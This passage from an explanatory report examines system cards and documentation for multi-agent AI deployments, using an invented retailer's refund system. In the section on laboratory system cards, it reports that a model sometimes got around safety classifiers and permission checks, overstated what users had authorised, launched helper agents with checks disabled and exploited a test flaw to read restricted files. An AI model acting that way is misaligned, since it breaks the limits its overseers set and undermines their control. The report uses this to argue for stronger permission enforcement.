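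An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may have thorough tests and rules that it hasn't published. The Index also excludes internal systems and agents built for one kind of task. It would exclude the refund system for both reasons, so these figures don't measure how well companies document their private deployments.

As of December 2026, the AI Agent Index home page still shows the 2025 edition, and there appears to be no newer one. Its entries describe products as they were on 31 December 2025, and many of those products have probably changed since.

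### The same information under 97 headings

Public information can still be hard to find. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and counted 947 different section names. Grouping these by meaning, they found 97 names for information about using a model, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licences. A program that compares cards would have to recognise all 97 usage headings to find out what each model is for, which is a good argument for shared field names.

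Mamirov and colleagues also built software that scores documentation for completeness and ran it on 50 models. For each item, the software searches the web for evidence. Three language models then label the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the software takes the majority label. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Several large developers reached about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

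Safety items carry the most weight. Documenting tests for deception is worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 points across 50 models. The models lost 148 of those points, more than for any other item.

Such cheap scoring could help a regulator decide which documents to read first, but it is weak evidence about any one model. The software measures whether information is present and detailed, but a detailed entry can be false. The three language models may also make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not correct. Mamirov and colleagues describe validating the software by running it on varied kinds of models, which does not show that human readers would give the same scores. The paper also describes the framework as having 23 subsections, but its list of weights has 36.

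None of the 36 items covers who may instruct an agent or which actions need human approval. A developer could therefore score 100% without disclosing anything about how several agents work together.

### Teams of agents in laboratory system cards

Some recent system cards from AI laboratories at least partly cover teams of agents. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration, in which a model directs other agents, among the capabilities tested. Such a test could help the retailer choose a model for Coordinator, but it can't show whether Coordinator has the right permissions.

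Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports faults found while monitoring the company's own use of the model. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

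A rate below 0.01% can still matter in a busy system. If the retailer's agents produced 100,000 outputs a month, the same rate would mean up to ten such cases. The real number could be very different, because Anthropic's staff use the model for other work and the retailer's tools offer fewer ways around a restriction. But the finding is useful for the refund card because it gives a reason to have the tool's server check a helper's permissions, so that the agent that starts the helper can't switch the check off.

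OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log. On 22 September 2026, the company corrected the model's results on a health test because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. On the same day, it reported updating some of its alignment tests and adding Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone who saved the original card has outdated figures, so the retailer should record the date of the laboratory system card it relied on, as well as the model's version.

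OpenAI reports that it monitors every use of tools in its external deployment of Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour. According to TechSpot, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone clears it within 30 minutes. The retailer's own escalation entries also have a time limit and a default, but 30 minutes would be far too long for refunds because a faulty Payments agent could reach its daily limit within minutes. The retailer can treat OpenAI's monitoring as an extra safeguard, but it still needs its own way to stop the agent.

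### Whether documentation changes decisions

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 21 empirical studies for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence to guide their design or evaluation. Most designers had tested their format by filling it in themselves, so they could not tell whether a less motivated person would do it well. Winecoff and Bogen found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance, although many practitioners believe it helps.

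In one study in the review, 23 practitioners received a scenario and a dataset, and some also received a document about the data. Those with the document were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. The others often recognised the same problems when the researcher pressed them, and both groups had difficulty turning their concerns into a plan. The sample was too small for a precise estimate, but the study suggests that a document helps readers notice a risk more than it helps them deal with it.

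The length of a document seems to matter too. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read a short card about one AI system and a full report about another, and wrote an email for or against each system. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park. Emails written from the card averaged 3.33 out of 5, against 2.12 for the report. People also worked faster with the card; compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes with it and ten with the report.

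Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high marks to emails that were specific, made a clear recommendation and used varied arguments, so an email could score well and still recommend the wrong decision. The study supports a short card over a long report, but it can't show that either is better than no document, because every participant had one. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports. The retailer could reasonably give an auditor a one-page summary with links to the full entries.

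Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards, in two batches, to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. The results differed between the two batches.

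| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their weekly downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, so this explanation is not very convincing. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference. Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people chose the right model or used it safely.

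All these studies concern datasets, models or single AI systems. No controlled or field study appears to have tested whether a system card for several agents improves people's decisions or prevents harm. The closest evidence is about instructions that agents read, such as ChatDev's clearer role prompts, but a card that only people read can't work in that way.

The retailer could test the card by showing ten employees the trace of a faulty refund, giving five of them the card as well, and asking everyone which agent to stop and whom to call. Ten people are too few to measure a modest benefit, but the trial could easily reveal an entry on the card that nobody understands.

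### Objections to system cards

Companies can include flattering facts in a card and omit the rest. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ethics guidelines with model documentation and found that developers emphasise capability and reliability but overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness. Of the 32,111 model cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74.3% had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on limitations.

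A fixed list of fields makes such omissions easier to see, especially if authors must write "unknown" or "withheld" instead of deleting a field. Some entries will be withheld for good reasons, such as keeping a partner's model confidential. But a fixed list doesn't reveal false entries, so someone outside the team has to test at least a few. It also can't make a company publish anything, and Staufer and colleagues conclude from the empty fields in their Index that voluntary reporting is not enough.

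Others object that a card is paperwork and controls nothing, which is true of any entry that neither software nor a person enforces. Winecoff and Bogen found studies in which practitioners copied text from earlier projects, even when it described a different system. Staff who identify a risk may also lack the authority to change the product. The card is still useful because an auditor can test the refund tool against it, and because it names an owner who can order a repair. The card's author should mark every unenforced rule.

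The cost is a problem for small teams. An employee with a background in AI research wrote the Hugging Face cards in about 40 minutes each, but each card covered only one model. Suppose the invented retailer's card takes 60 hours to write and five hours a month to maintain. That is 120 hours in the first year, or €3,600 at €30 an hour. A shop with 200 refunds a month could hardly justify that expense.

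Such a shop could start by documenting only the agents, tools and messages involved in the action that could do the most damage. That might take six hours. Writing entries while building the system also saves time. Winecoff and Bogen found that people forget details and then have to reconstruct them. The people who write documentation often don't benefit from it, so a manager has to set aside time for the work.

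The worry about false reassurance is harder to answer. Some practitioners in the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed feared that a list of known risks would make readers feel too safe. Readers might also mistake a description of safeguards for a guarantee. The problem gets worse when the system changes, because the outdated card can look just as convincing. The card's author can list the untested parts and the date of the last test at the top, but there is little evidence on how much such warnings help. A reader who intends to rely on the card should check at least part of it.

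### A short test for a reviewer

The reviewer picks one high-risk action and traces its owner, tools, messages, data, approval and log through the card. The reviewer should choose the action so that the card's author can't prepare one good example. The test below uses the €180 refund for the missing coat and a flawed version of the retailer's card.

| Question | Entry in the flawed card (invented) | What the reviewer notices |
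|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | Head of refunds | Nothing wrong; the company register names this person and a deputy |
| Which tool carries out the action? | Refund tool, called only by Payments; approval number required for any payment above €100 | Two payments of €90 would need no approval |
| Which messages lead to it? | Intake sends case updates to Coordinator; Coordinator instructs Payments | The card does not classify case updates as instructions or data |
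| What data supports the decision? | Case summary | Coordinator writes the summary; the employee does not receive the customer's own words or the reply from Claims |
| Who approves it, and what happens if nobody answers? | Employee on duty; the request proceeds after eight hours | A refund can go out without a decision |
| What does the log keep? | Approval number, amount and time, for 13 months | The log has no approver's name, so a timeout looks like an approval |

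Every question on this card has an answer, so a check for missing fields would pass it. The faults become obvious when the reviewer follows one case through. As with the €80 jumper, Coordinator mistakes the customer's remark about a phone call for an approval and writes "approved by phone" in the summary. The employee on duty is ill and nobody answers. After eight hours, the software issues an approval number and Payments sends €180. An auditor who checks the log in March will find what looks like a normal approval.

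The retailer should fix the timeout first, because it defeats the approval rule even when every message is accurate. An unanswered request should go to the deputy, with no payment in the meantime. Next, the retailer should apply the approval limit to the whole order. It should also give the employee the original evidence, add an entry to the message table that classifies case updates as data, and record the approver's name in the log.

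The reviewer should then submit a €180 refund in a test copy of the system and leave the request unanswered. The card may be wrong about the timeout, and the refund tool may already block the payment. In that case the retailer has to correct only the card.

If the reviewer finds no fault, that is only weak evidence about the rest of the card. Suppose a larger system has 20 high-risk actions and the entries for four of them contain a serious fault. A reviewer who checks one at random has a 20% chance of finding a fault. With three, the chance is

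1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18) ≈ 0.51.

The retailer's list of graded actions has only three that need approval, so a reviewer can trace them all.
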